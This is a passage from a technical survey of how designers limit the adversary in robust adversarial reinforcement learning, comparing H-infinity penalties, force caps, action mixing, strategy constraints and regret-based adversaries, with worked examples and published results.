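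The threshold is a convention, like a significance level in statistics, so two careful designers can choose different values of $\gamma$. The method also depends on future conditions resembling those in the record. If the boat takes on a heavier load next month, it may produce an error that the old data would have ruled out.

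## Ways of limiting an adversary in reinforcement learning

When a robot learns to walk in a simulator, there is no Riccati equation to test, and its trainers rarely know the gain of their modeling error, but they still have to decide how strong the adversary may be. Since 2000, researchers have penalized the adversary's effort, which is what gamma does in an H-infinity game. Their other methods don't set gamma itself. They cap the adversary's force, give it a share of the protagonist's actions, constrain its strategy, or restrict how often it acts or learns.

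### A charge for effort

Morimoto and Doya brought gamma into reinforcement learning by adding the disturbance player's penalty to the reward. Both agents work with the augmented reward

$$q = r(x,u) + \gamma^2 |w|^2$$

which the control agent tries to raise and the disturbing agent tries to lower. Let $V(x)$ be the value of state $x$ when both agents play optimally, let $f$ be the rate at which the state changes, and let $\tau$ be the time constant of discounting. The value then satisfies

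$$\frac{1}{\tau} V(x) = \max_u \min_w \left[\, r(x,u) + \gamma^2 |w|^2 + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,u,w) \right]$$

If the disturbance enters the dynamics through a term $g(x)\,w$, setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the worst push:

$$w = -\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\, g(x)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}$$

The adversary pushes harder in states where a small displacement would reduce the reward more. For a given slope of $V$, doubling gamma divides the push by four.

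The agents can learn these policies without knowing $f$. Each adds random noise to its actions, while a critic estimates $V$ and computes whether the result was better or worse than expected. The control agent shifts its policy in the direction of the noise when the result was better than expected, and the disturbing agent does so when it was worse.

Morimoto and Doya first tried this with $\gamma = 2$ on a pendulum close to upright, which they treated as a linear system. They started from a controller that already stabilized the pendulum. The learned value function converged to the Riccati solution, and the two policies came close to the exact ones. For the full swing-up task, they used $\gamma = 0.22$ and the reward $\cos\theta - 1 - 0.04u^2$. This produced the controller described in the background section, which coped with the heavier pendulum.

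The values 2 and 0.22 are easier to compare relative to the threshold for gamma in each task. If both agents apply torque to the pendulum in the same way, the Riccati equation contains the difference between $1/R$ and $1/\gamma^2$, where $R$ is the control agent's penalty per unit of squared torque. Without discounting, the game near the upright position then has a finite value only if $\gamma^2 > R$, so the threshold is $\sqrt{R}$. In the linear test, $R = 1$, so the threshold is 1 and the chosen gamma is twice as high. In the swing-up task, $R = 0.04$, so the threshold is 0.2 and the chosen gamma is only 10 percent higher. The swing-up adversary was therefore much stronger relative to its opponent than the adversary in the linear test. Morimoto and Doya don't explain how they chose 0.22.

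### A cap on force

Pinto and colleagues dropped the charge. In their method, usually abbreviated RARL, the adversary's reward is simply the protagonist's with the sign reversed, and each component of its force has a fixed limit at every step:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E} \sum_k r\big(s(k), u(k), w(k)\big), \qquad |w_i(k)| \le W$$

Here $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary's, and $s(k)$ is the state. The designer also limits the adversary by choosing where its forces act. For the one-legged Hopper, the adversary can push the foot but not the torso. The table lists these choices and the average return of the best policy from ordinary training and from RARL, both tested without a disturbance. The Ant results come from the conference version of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

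| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | center of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in fluid) | center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |
| Ant (four legs) | all four feet | 5299 | 5482 |

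RARL's best policies gained 3 to 8 percent on three tasks and lost about 1 percent on two. Its advantage was larger across the 50 training runs per task, with a better average return on the four tasks that Pinto and colleagues plotted. It also performed better when they changed masses and friction after training. These 2017 results come from networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

Pinto and colleagues compare a stronger adversary to a stricter criterion of risk, based only on a smaller and worse fraction of possible outcomes. But they give no formula connecting force to that fraction, and they do not report the numerical caps on force or a rule for choosing them. In the released software, the user enters a maximum force.

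### The boat under a cap

The boat example shows how a cap on the adversary differs from a penalty. Suppose the current can push by at most $W$ per step, with no penalty for pushing. The worst-case current then always pushes outward at full force. The boat is at least $W$ from its mark after every push, and the corrections must average at least $W$ to keep it from drifting away. The average cost per step is therefore at least $2W^2$, which the full correction achieves exactly.

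Near the mark, the best controller corrects the whole error whether $W$ is 0.01 or 100. This is the most cautious design on gamma's range, the one that belongs to $\gamma^* = \sqrt 2$. Farther out, a full correction costs more than it saves. Working backwards from the region near the mark gives the best correction at each distance on an endless run:

| Distance, in multiples of $W$ | Share of the error corrected | Gamma that gives the same share |
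|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 100% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 89% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.81 |
| 10 | 71% | 2.35 |
| very far | 62% (LQR) | ∞ |

Lowering the cap thus shrinks the region in which the controller is cautious, but leaves it just as cautious near the mark. The hard energy budget behaved similarly. The opponent's strength depends on how large the cap is relative to the distances that occur in training. A cap of 1 makes the opponent severe if every run starts within 2 of the mark, but mild if most runs start at 20.

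The boat's average cost is finite for every $W$, so a cap doesn't produce a breakdown like the one at $\gamma^*$ unless the engine is also limited. With a limited engine, as in the earlier saturation example, the boat drifts away once $W$ exceeds the engine's limit. Forces can't be compared this simply for a walking robot, because a push on a foot and a torque at a knee have different effects in every posture.

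A designer can also combine a cap with a charge. Han, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, trained a cart-and-pole controller whose actions could reach 20 against an adversary capped at 5. They write $\eta$ for the attenuation level and set it to 1. Their theorem uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that should shrink on average as the system runs. Suppose this function $L$ lies between two constant multiples of the cost $c$, and satisfies

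$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s') - L(s)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,|w| - (\alpha_3 + 1)\,c(s)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha_3$ a positive constant. The system then has a gain of at most $\eta/(\alpha_3+1)$. With their settings, this would be one half. The condition has to hold for a whole range of starting states and disturbances, while the training program enforces it only approximately, on sampled steps, so the theorem does not certify the trained network.

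The penalty is also inconsistent, because the controller's update uses the square of the disturbance while the adversary's objective, as printed, uses its magnitude. A penalty proportional to magnitude can't contain an adversary whose effect grows with the square of the disturbance, since the effect of a large enough disturbance always outweighs the penalty. Under that objective, the cap would have to be the main limit on the adversary.

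After training, Han and colleagues hit the cart once, at step 100, with an impulse of 80 or more. Their controller fell less often than one trained with RARL under the same cap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the disturbance penalty, because the controllers' learning rules also differed.

### A share of the protagonist's actions

A cap requires a simulator in which the adversary can push on the robot's body. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary act through the protagonist's own motors instead. A single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets its strength, in one of two ways. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action $\bar u$ replaces the protagonist's action $u$ with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy version, the robot always executes a blend of the two:

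$$\text{executed action} = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,\bar u$$

At $\alpha = 0$, both versions reduce to ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to sudden shoves and the noisy version to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight.

Both versions limit the adversary only because motors have limits, since even 1 percent of an unlimited force is unlimited. If actions lie between $-U$ and $U$, the blend in the noisy version caps the adversary's force at $\alpha U$ and the protagonist's at $(1-\alpha)U$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $U = 1$, the adversary in the noisy version can push by 0.1 at every step, an energy of 0.01 per step. In the probabilistic version, it can push by 1 at one step in ten, an average energy of 0.1 per step, which is ten times as much for the same $\alpha$.

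The noisy version has a threshold that we can compute in a simple unstable system. Suppose the error $x$ grows by 10 percent per step without control, like the tilt of a falling pole, and the largest possible action is $U = 1$. Without an adversary, the protagonist can recover from any error below 10. With the blend, the protagonist can contribute at most $1 - \alpha$ and the adversary can oppose it with up to $\alpha$, so recovery requires $0.1|x| < 1 - 2\alpha$. The limit on the error drops to 8 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 6 at $\alpha = 0.2$, and zero at $\alpha = 0.5$.

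The two versions also differ in whether the order of moves matters. In the probabilistic version, only one agent's action takes effect at any step, so neither agent can gain by reacting to the other's current choice. Tessler and colleagues prove that this game has a saddle point in deterministic policies and that an exact form of their algorithm converges to its value. In the noisy version, both actions enter the same sum, as in the game with payoff $(u-w)^2$ from the background section, and the best policy may have to be random.

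The probabilistic version has its own guarantee. Its solution is the best policy against the worst model in the set of all models obtained by giving a fraction $\alpha$ of the control to another policy. This set is narrower than the one gamma covers, because it covers only errors that misusing the motors could produce, which may exclude an ice patch under one foot. The proof also assumes exact computation, and Tessler and colleagues describe the version with neural networks as a heuristic.

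They trained the Hopper with $\alpha$ set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and tested the final policies without an adversary on body masses that had not occurred in training. The probabilistic version did best between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings sometimes changed the results drastically. They used 0.1 for both versions on the other tasks. On most of these, both versions beat ordinary training even without disturbances. However, the probabilistic version did worse at balancing a pole, where they suspect the adversary was too strong.

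The improvement had different sources in the two versions. In one experiment, the protagonist acted alone while collecting data, and the adversary affected only the learning update. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so most of its improvement came from the update. The probabilistic version also needed the adversary to interfere during data collection. That interference also served as exploration, since this version beat ordinary training even when the protagonist added no random noise to its own actions.

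### A constraint on the adversary's strategy

Yu, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach*, treat many of these methods as one game in which each agent has to choose its policy from a permitted set. Their worked example is the linear-quadratic game with a charge on the disturbance, where the adversary's strategy is a matrix $L$ with $w = Lx$. They add a constraint:

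$$Q - L^{\top} R_w L \succeq 0$$

$R_w$ is the matrix form of $\gamma^2$, and $\succeq 0$ means positive semidefinite. Multiplying by the state on both sides shows that, in every state, the penalty on the adversary's push may not exceed the penalty on the state. For the boat, this means $|w| \le |x|/\gamma$. The permitted push grows in proportion to the error, so the constraint does not set a fixed limit on force or total energy.

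The constraint prevents the objective from falling without bound, which is the opposite of the usual breakdown. The controller minimizes its cost minus the adversary's charge. If the adversary temporarily learns to push by more than $|x|/\gamma$, the charge exceeds the state penalty at every step, and a controller that does nothing can make the objective arbitrarily negative by letting the boat drift away. When the adversary obeys the constraint, the controller has to stabilize the system to do well.

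At the saddle point the constraint is slack, at least for the boat. At $\gamma = 2$ the worst disturbance is $0.19x$ and the limit is $0.5x$. The adversary's strength therefore still depends on $R_w$, not on the constraint. The constraint keeps the search away from strategies for which the game makes no sense.

To enforce it, Yu and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a positive definite matrix, and change the objective to

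$$C(K,L) - \big\langle \Lambda,\; L^{\top} R_w L - Q \big\rangle$$

where $C(K,L)$ is the original payoff, $K$ is the controller's matrix, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The controller's side sets $\Lambda$. Whenever the adversary breaks the constraint, that side improves its objective by raising $\Lambda$, which makes the violation more expensive. The same device could enforce a hard energy budget.

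The experiment used a point mass with a position and a velocity, and set $R_w = 20$, or $\gamma \approx 4.47$. The exact solution has gains of 0.491 on position and 1.360 on velocity, compared with 0.422 and 1.244 for LQR, so this adversary is fairly mild. Two standard gradient methods diverged when the step size exceeded $10^{-5}$, while the new method stayed stable at larger steps. All three methods were trying to solve the same game with the same penalty on the adversary, so training can fail because of the learning algorithm even if $\gamma$ is well above its threshold.

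### How often the adversary acts and learns

The probability $\alpha$ already limits how often an adversary acts. A related limit restricts how its actions vary over time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that earlier methods typically study disturbances that are independent from one step to the next, while real ones, such as wind, are usually linked. A rule that the push may change only slowly would exclude a current that reverses direction at every step, but it would not weaken the worst case for an LQR-controlled boat, which is a steady push.

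Many training schemes also limit the adversary's learning. Pinto and colleagues freeze one agent while the other learns. Tessler and colleagues update the protagonist ten times per adversary update in the probabilistic version and once per adversary update in the noisy version. This ratio does not change the game itself. Given enough time, a slow-learning adversary could reach the same strategy as a fast one, so the ratio affects only which opponents the protagonist meets during training.

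This can matter a great deal in practice. When Tessler and colleagues reversed the ratio in favor of the adversary, their theory predicted no change for the probabilistic version, but performance dropped. They offer two possible reasons, which the experiment does not separate: the protagonist received fewer updates in the same number of steps, or the stronger adversary drove it toward a worse solution early on.

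### Why one price does not match one cap

In the boat's table, a single cap corresponds to a different gamma at each distance. The mismatch is greater in nonlinear tasks. An adversary whose effort is penalized scales its push to the slope of the value function, while a capped adversary uses only the sign of that slope and pushes at full force. The slope is very different for a pendulum that hangs straight down and one that is about to tip over. Setting the cap to the largest push that a given penalty produces therefore makes the adversary too strong in the calm states, while setting it to a typical push makes the adversary too weak in the critical ones.

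Some caps on the adversary's push have no equivalent penalty on its energy, even in a single state. Suppose a robot falls only if a push reaches 5, and loses 100 units of reward when it falls. A push of 5 uses 25 units of energy, so the adversary does nothing when the penalty exceeds 4 per unit and pushes with exactly 5 when it is lower. No penalty produces a push of 3, but a cap of 3 does, and it may teach the robot to stand more firmly.

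If the adversary can reduce the return of an episode by at most $D$, it never gains by using more than $D/\gamma^2$ of energy. The game then has a finite value at every gamma above zero, so checking for an infinite value no longer works as a test of whether gamma is too low. The gain bound can still fail for small disturbances, as it can in saturating systems.

### The limits side by side

The table compares the limits as designers normally use them. The last column assumes that training finds the exact solution of the game, which no method for neural networks guarantees.

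| Limit | Units | Is the push finite without a cap? | Does the permitted or chosen push depend on the state? | Can one compute a threshold? | Guarantee at the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, linear system | output size per unit of disturbance | yes, above $\gamma^*$ | yes, in proportion to it | yes, by bisection | gain of at most $\gamma$ against any disturbance |
| Gamma, nonlinear task | reward per unit of energy, after squaring | yes, if the possible loss is bounded | yes, through the slope of the value | only for the linear approximation | gain bound, if the game has a finite value |
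| Force cap | force | no, the cap is the limit | no | only in simple systems | worst-case return for forces within the cap, at the chosen points |
| Noisy share $\alpha$ | none | no, it needs limited motors | no | only in simple systems | worst-case return for blended actions |
| Takeover probability $\alpha$ | none | no, it needs limited motors | no | no general method | best policy for the worst model in the set that $\alpha$ defines |
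| Constraint on $L$, with a charge | same as gamma | yes, in proportion to the state | yes | yes, for the underlying linear game | same as gamma |
| Learning ratio | updates per update | no | no | no | none |

Gamma is the only limit in the table that uses the same number for the adversary's penalty and the protagonist's guarantee. A force cap of 5 limits how hard the adversary may push, but the designer has to measure the protagonist's worst-case return under that cap separately. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting $\alpha$ vary with the state, which would bring mixing closer to gamma in one respect, but the designer would then have to choose a function instead of one number.

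### Settings in recent work

Recent papers use both families of limits. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) trains deep networks as the two players in an H-infinity game for quadrotor control. Lee and Lee compare their own method with RARL and both kinds of mixing on simulated pendulums. For mixing, they use $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Tessler and colleagues tuned on the Hopper. For RARL, they switch which agent learns every 10 episodes and cap the force at 2.5 on a single pendulum and 5 on a double one.

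These caps are small compared with the motors' maximum forces on the cart, which are 300 and 500. But the adversary pushes on the light pole, where a small force has a large effect. Lee and Lee don't derive the caps from the dynamics, so neither number would carry over to another robot.

Their results for the single pendulum suggest that the inherited $\alpha$ does not carry over well either. The table gives the average discounted cost over 20 training runs, with the adversary removed:

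| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 |
| RARL, cap of 2.5 | 0.59 | 28.5 |
| Probabilistic mixing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 4.24 | 43.3 |
| Noisy mixing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.17 | 34.7 |

The capped adversary made almost no difference, while both kinds of mixing raised the cost with and without the force. On the double pendulum, Lee and Lee also trained a controller against random forces with a standard deviation of 3 instead of a learning adversary. This controller had a lower cost than RARL when the test force was between 0 and 2, and in eight of nine combinations of link masses. RARL did better at a force of 4. A learned adversary under a fixed cap should therefore be compared with training on random noise.

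## When the adversary is too strong for training to succeed

On the single pendulum, the capped adversary that Lee and Lee trained was too weak to make much difference. An adversary can also be so strong that it wins every episode, and the protagonist learns nothing from losing. This can happen for three reasons:

- No policy can do the task against this adversary, so only a weaker adversary will help.
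- A good policy exists, but the protagonist's current one fails before it has had time to improve. A better starting policy may help.
- The game has a solution and both agents start from reasonable policies, but the learning rule leads them away from it. A different rule may then succeed at the same adversary strength.

In a linear system without force limits, every controller fails when $\gamma$ is below $\gamma^*$, and a particular controller fails at any $\gamma$ below its own gain. In a simulator, the trainer usually sees only a low return, which looks much the same in either case.

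### A task that no policy can do

Suppose the tilt of a top-heavy pole grows by 20 percent per step unless the protagonist corrects it. Both agents have limited force, and the adversary picks its push after seeing the correction:

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad |u(k)| \le 1, \quad |w(k)| \le W$$

The protagonist wants to keep the tilt within some limit $c$. In the worst case the tilt is already at $c$. It grows to $1.2c$, the protagonist takes off 1, and the adversary adds $W$. The pole stays within the limit only if

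$$1.2\,c - 1 + W \le c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c \le \frac{1-W}{0.2}$$

The limit also must be at least $W$, because the adversary can always bring the tilt to $W$ or more with a single push. Both conditions can hold only if $W \le 1/1.2$, or about 0.83. The adversary can therefore win with less force than the protagonist has, because each push grows by 20 percent before the protagonist can respond.

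The last column of the table shows how long a run lasts if the pole starts upright and both agents play as well as possible. A run ends when the tilt exceeds 5, or after 1,000 steps.

| Adversary's cap $W$ | Largest tilt the protagonist can hold | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.85 | none | 22 |
| 0.9 | none | 15 |
| 1 | none | 10 |
| 1.5 | none | 5 |

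If the protagonist earns a reward of 1 per step, its return equals the length of the run. This return drops sharply at the threshold but stays finite on both sides, unlike the value of the H-infinity game when $\gamma$ falls below $\gamma^*$. With a quadratic cost and an endless run, the total cost would be infinite above the threshold. The tilt there eventually grows by 20 percent per step and its square by 44 percent, so even the discounted total is infinite unless the discount factor is below about 0.69. Most robot tasks have bounded rewards and runs of limited length, so their returns stay finite and don't show this divergence.

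A low return doesn't show that the task is impossible. At $W = 0.8$, a protagonist that never uses more than 90 percent of its force lasts only 16 steps, although a better policy could hold the pole up indefinitely. At $W = 0.9$, even the best possible policy lasts only 15 steps.

Finding the largest safe cap takes a separate calculation that includes the motor's limit, because $\gamma^*$ for the linear model doesn't depend on $W$. With a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ and no force limits, the best controller cancels the whole error with $u = -1.2x$, which gives $\gamma^* = \sqrt{2.44}$, or about 1.56. This value measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances small enough for the motor to correct.

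### Impossible levels and regret

Some adversaries design the environment instead of pushing on a robot. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a protagonist agent to find a goal in a maze while an adversary placed the walls, the goal and the starting point. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, its best strategy is to wall off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, so the protagonist has nothing to learn from.

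Their solution is to reward the adversary for regret, the difference between what the protagonist achieved and what it could have achieved in the same environment. They estimate this with a third agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same levels:

$$\text{regret} = \text{return of the antagonist} - \text{return of the protagonist}$$

On an impossible level, both agents fail and the regret is zero. The adversary therefore has to find levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary does best with the easiest such level, because the antagonist finishes it fastest. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder levels.

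The same idea works for the pole. Suppose the adversary chooses a cap $W$ between 0 and 1.5 and always pushes outward at that cap, against the protagonist that uses at most 90 percent of its own force. An adversary that minimizes the return chooses 1.5, where even the best policy lasts only 5 steps. This protagonist lasts as long, so the regret is zero. The regret is also zero up to $W = 0.75$, where 90 percent of the force is enough. At $W = 0.8$ it is $1000 - 16 = 984$, and at 0.9 it is 4. An adversary rewarded for regret therefore chooses a cap between 0.75 and 0.83, where this protagonist fails and a better one would succeed.

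Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the returns form two groups, successes and failures, and the gap between the groups is larger than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then the policy that minimizes the worst-case regret does too. Failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret larger than the spread within a group.

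They call their method PAIRED and estimate regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. They then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against the purely hostile adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. In another, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others in none. However, the estimate depends on the antagonist's ability. If a level is solvable but the antagonist can't solve it, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary has no incentive to build it.

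The method also applies to forces. On a version of the Hopper, the adversary added torques to the joints, and the limit on those torques rose from 10 to 100 percent of the protagonist's strength over 300 training iterations. Once the purely hostile adversary had full strength, the protagonist's return fell to zero and stayed there, which did not happen under PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the hostile adversary had made the task unsolvable. This is plausible, since equal force is already too much for the pole, but they don't test whether another policy could still have made the Hopper hop.

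A single limit on the adversary can also be harmless in most states and decisive in a few. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. If there is a slightly longer way around, a strong attack on the bridge teaches the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the same attack makes the task impossible even with unlimited training. They therefore require every attack to leave some of the possible return within reach. For each state $s$ and action $a$,

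$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{calm}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

where each $Q$ is the return of the best policy for that condition: under the chosen attack, under the worst attack allowed, and with no attack. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that has to remain achievable. In a small grid world with a large set of allowed attacks, ordinary worst-case planning produced an agent that stayed away from the goal altogether. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reached it.

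### A starting policy that is too fragile

In a simulator it is hard to tell a bad starting policy from a bad learning rule. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore studied RARL's alternating training on linear systems, where they could compute every quantity exactly. Their main example has one state:

$$x(k+1) = 2.7\,x(k) - 0.45\,u(k) - 0.15\,w(k), \qquad \text{payoff } \sum_k \left( x(k)^2 + u(k)^2 - 2.0736\,w(k)^2 \right)$$

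The penalty is $\gamma^2 = 2.0736$, so $\gamma = 1.44$. Without control, the state nearly triples at every step. The protagonist plays $u = -Kx$ and the adversary plays $w = -Lx$, so each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The saddle point is at $K = -5.4957$ and $L = 0.8834$. $K$ is negative because the input enters with a minus sign.

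The gain of a protagonist with feedback $K$ is

$$\text{gain}(K) = \frac{0.15\,\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1 - |2.7 + 0.45K|}$$

| $K$ | What it is | Multiplier without an adversary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | fragile start | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| −5.20 | LQR | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| −5.50 | saddle point | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| −6 | lowest possible gain | 0 | 0.91 |
| −6.6 | robust start | −0.27 | 1.37 |

The optimal attenuation level is therefore about 0.91. A level of 1.44 is 58 percent higher, and the game has a solution there. The protagonist is robustly stabilizing at 1.44 if $K$ lies between about −6.66 and −4.95.

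Zhang and colleagues' first starting point is $K = -4.6$ and $L = 0$. The state shrinks to 63 percent of its size at each step, but the gain of 1.91 is above 1.44, so the adversary's payoff has no upper limit. From a starting state of 1, the payoff is 37 at $L = 0$, 51 at $L = 1$, 103 at $L = 2$ and 513 at $L = 2.4$, and it goes to infinity as $L$ approaches 2.47, where the state stops shrinking. An adversary that improves its policy while the protagonist stays fixed moves steadily toward instability, and even a step size of $10^{-10}$ only delays this.

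The result depends on who learns first. Zhang and colleagues train the adversary first, while Pinto and colleagues' original scheme starts with the protagonist. If the protagonist here first learned against an inactive adversary, it would reach the LQR controller, $K = -5.20$, which has a gain of 1.24, so the adversary's best response would be finite. Training the protagonist first does not always prevent the failure, however, because LQR on the boat still fails in this way at $\gamma = 1.7$.

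A safer approach is to lower the protagonist's gain before adversarial training begins. Zhang and colleagues change $K$ slightly in both directions, measure the gain each time, and move in the direction that reduces it. Starting from $K = -4.6$, they continue until the gain is below 1.44 and then switch on the adversary. The two agents then alternate single updates and quickly converge to the saddle point. The method requires computing the gain or estimating it from experiments, which is realistic for a linear system but much harder for a walking robot.

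### A learning rule that diverges

The second experiment starts from $K = -6.6$, whose gain of 1.37 is below 1.44. The adversary now has a finite best response, and 100 updates with a step size of 0.005 bring it close to $L = -2.5606$. The system is still stable at that point, but training fails when the protagonist then learns against the fixed adversary.

With $L$ fixed at this value, the adversary's penalty is $2.0736 \times 2.5606^2$, or about 13.6 times the squared state, at every step. The protagonist's objective is its own cost minus this penalty. From a starting state of 1, it takes these values:

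| Protagonist's $K$ | Objective |
|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 4.6 |
| −3.2 | −10.1 |
| −3 | −53.7 |
| approaching −2.92 | −∞ |

The protagonist first improves by moving toward sensible values of $K$, but then moves past them. Near $K = -3$, its cost per step is smaller than the adversary's penalty, so a larger state lowers the objective. The protagonist learns to let the state grow, and the system becomes unstable at $K = -2.92$. A smaller step size doesn't help, because the objective has no minimum while the adversary stays fixed.

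The constraint that Yu and colleagues place on the adversary would prevent this. It was harmless in the boat's game, but here it would exclude the solution, because the adversary's penalty at the saddle point is 1.62 times the squared state and the constraint allows at most 1 times.

Zhang and colleagues solve the problem with a double loop. The inner loop trains the adversary until it reaches its best response $L(K_n)$ to the current protagonist. The outer loop then makes just one small update to the protagonist:

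$$K_{n+1} = K_n - \eta\,\nabla_K C\big(K_n, L(K_n)\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $C$ is the payoff, $\eta$ the step size and $\Sigma$ a matrix that records how large the states are along the run. Multiplying by its inverse turns the ordinary gradient into the natural policy gradient, which corrects for differences in scale between the states. The step size may be at most

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\,\lVert R_u + B^{\top}\tilde P B \rVert}$$

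where $R_u$ is the penalty on the protagonist's input and $\tilde P$ is the future cost as inflated by the worst disturbance, the same quantity as $F$ in the one-step game.

If the first protagonist is robustly stabilizing, every later one is too, and the sequence converges to the saddle point. The proof guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of outer updates. The inner loop's error shrinks faster, by at least a constant factor per update, if the step size is small enough and the loop starts from a stable pair, which $L = 0$ ensures. In the one-state example, the largest permitted steps take $K$ from −6.6 to −5.78, then −5.52, then −5.50. This run has the same starting point and attenuation level as the failed run and differs only in the learning rule.

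Alternating best responses can also succeed. If the protagonist starts from LQR, $K$ moves from −5.20 to −5.66 and then −5.41, approaching −5.50. Zhang and colleagues report similarly mixed results for simpler rules. Updating both agents at once, or giving the adversary a single update per turn, usually works from a robustly stabilizing start, but some cases with several adversary updates per turn fail even from such a start. From a fragile start, all of these rules have mixed results.

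It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. The double loop trains the adversary fully before each small change to the protagonist, while Tessler and colleagues got worse results when they gave the adversary more updates than the protagonist. In their experiments, actions were bounded and the networks only approximated a best response, so neither result refutes the other. In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. Another criticized the guaranteed convergence as slow and pointed out that the faster variant needs a model of the system. A third objected that the paper does not rigorously prove that the condition on the starting policy is necessary.

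For linear systems with unknown dynamics, one can also avoid alternating training. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates the system from data and builds a set of models consistent with those data. It then selects a model from the set for which the game's Riccati equation has a solution, and uses that model to compute both players' strategies. The method has a bound on its regret, here meaning the loss accumulated while learning. It assumes that the data remain varied enough to reveal the system's dynamics.

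### Force caps on simulated robots

The most direct test of force caps comes from Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*. They argue that in an unstable system it is easier to learn how to knock the robot over than how to keep it up. An adversary that learns faster then fills the training data with failures. Their remedy, called DICARL, restrains both agents with an inequality from H-infinity control:

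$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2\,|w| - |r(s)|\right)$$

Here $F$ is a Lyapunov function, $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is the reward, and the constant $\lambda$ corresponds to gamma. As in the linear game, summing the inequalities over a run bounds the total output, in this case the reward signal, in terms of the total disturbance. But Zhai and colleagues use magnitudes where H-infinity control uses squares, so the values of $\lambda$ and gamma are not comparable.

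During training, each agent maximizes its usual objective minus a multiple of

$$\Delta L = F(s') - F(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|r(s)| - \lambda^2\,|w|\right)$$

The protagonist therefore gets an extra incentive to reduce $F$, and the adversary is penalized for raising it. Unlike gamma's penalty, however, the last term rewards larger pushes, because the formula subtracts $\lambda^2|w|$ and the adversary tries to make $\Delta L$ small. The constraint discourages pushes that do a lot of damage for their size, but not large pushes as such, so the adversary still needs a force cap.

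The theorem behind the constraint also doesn't describe the trained networks very well. It suits a reward that measures error and shrinks to zero when there is none. In the standard pendulum task, the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so on an endless run without disturbances, the total reward would grow forever while the bound stayed fixed. The theorem also requires $F$ to be nonnegative, but Zhai and colleagues train it to match an advantage estimate, which is negative when an action is worse than average. In these tasks, the constraint is better understood as a regularizer than as a guarantee.

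They first compared five methods, all with the same learning algorithm, on four simulated robots. After training, they multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, which gives 100 combinations. They counted a policy as coping with a combination if it failed in fewer than 2 percent of test episodes. The table shows the average number of combinations each method coped with.

| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
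|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Noisy mixing | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

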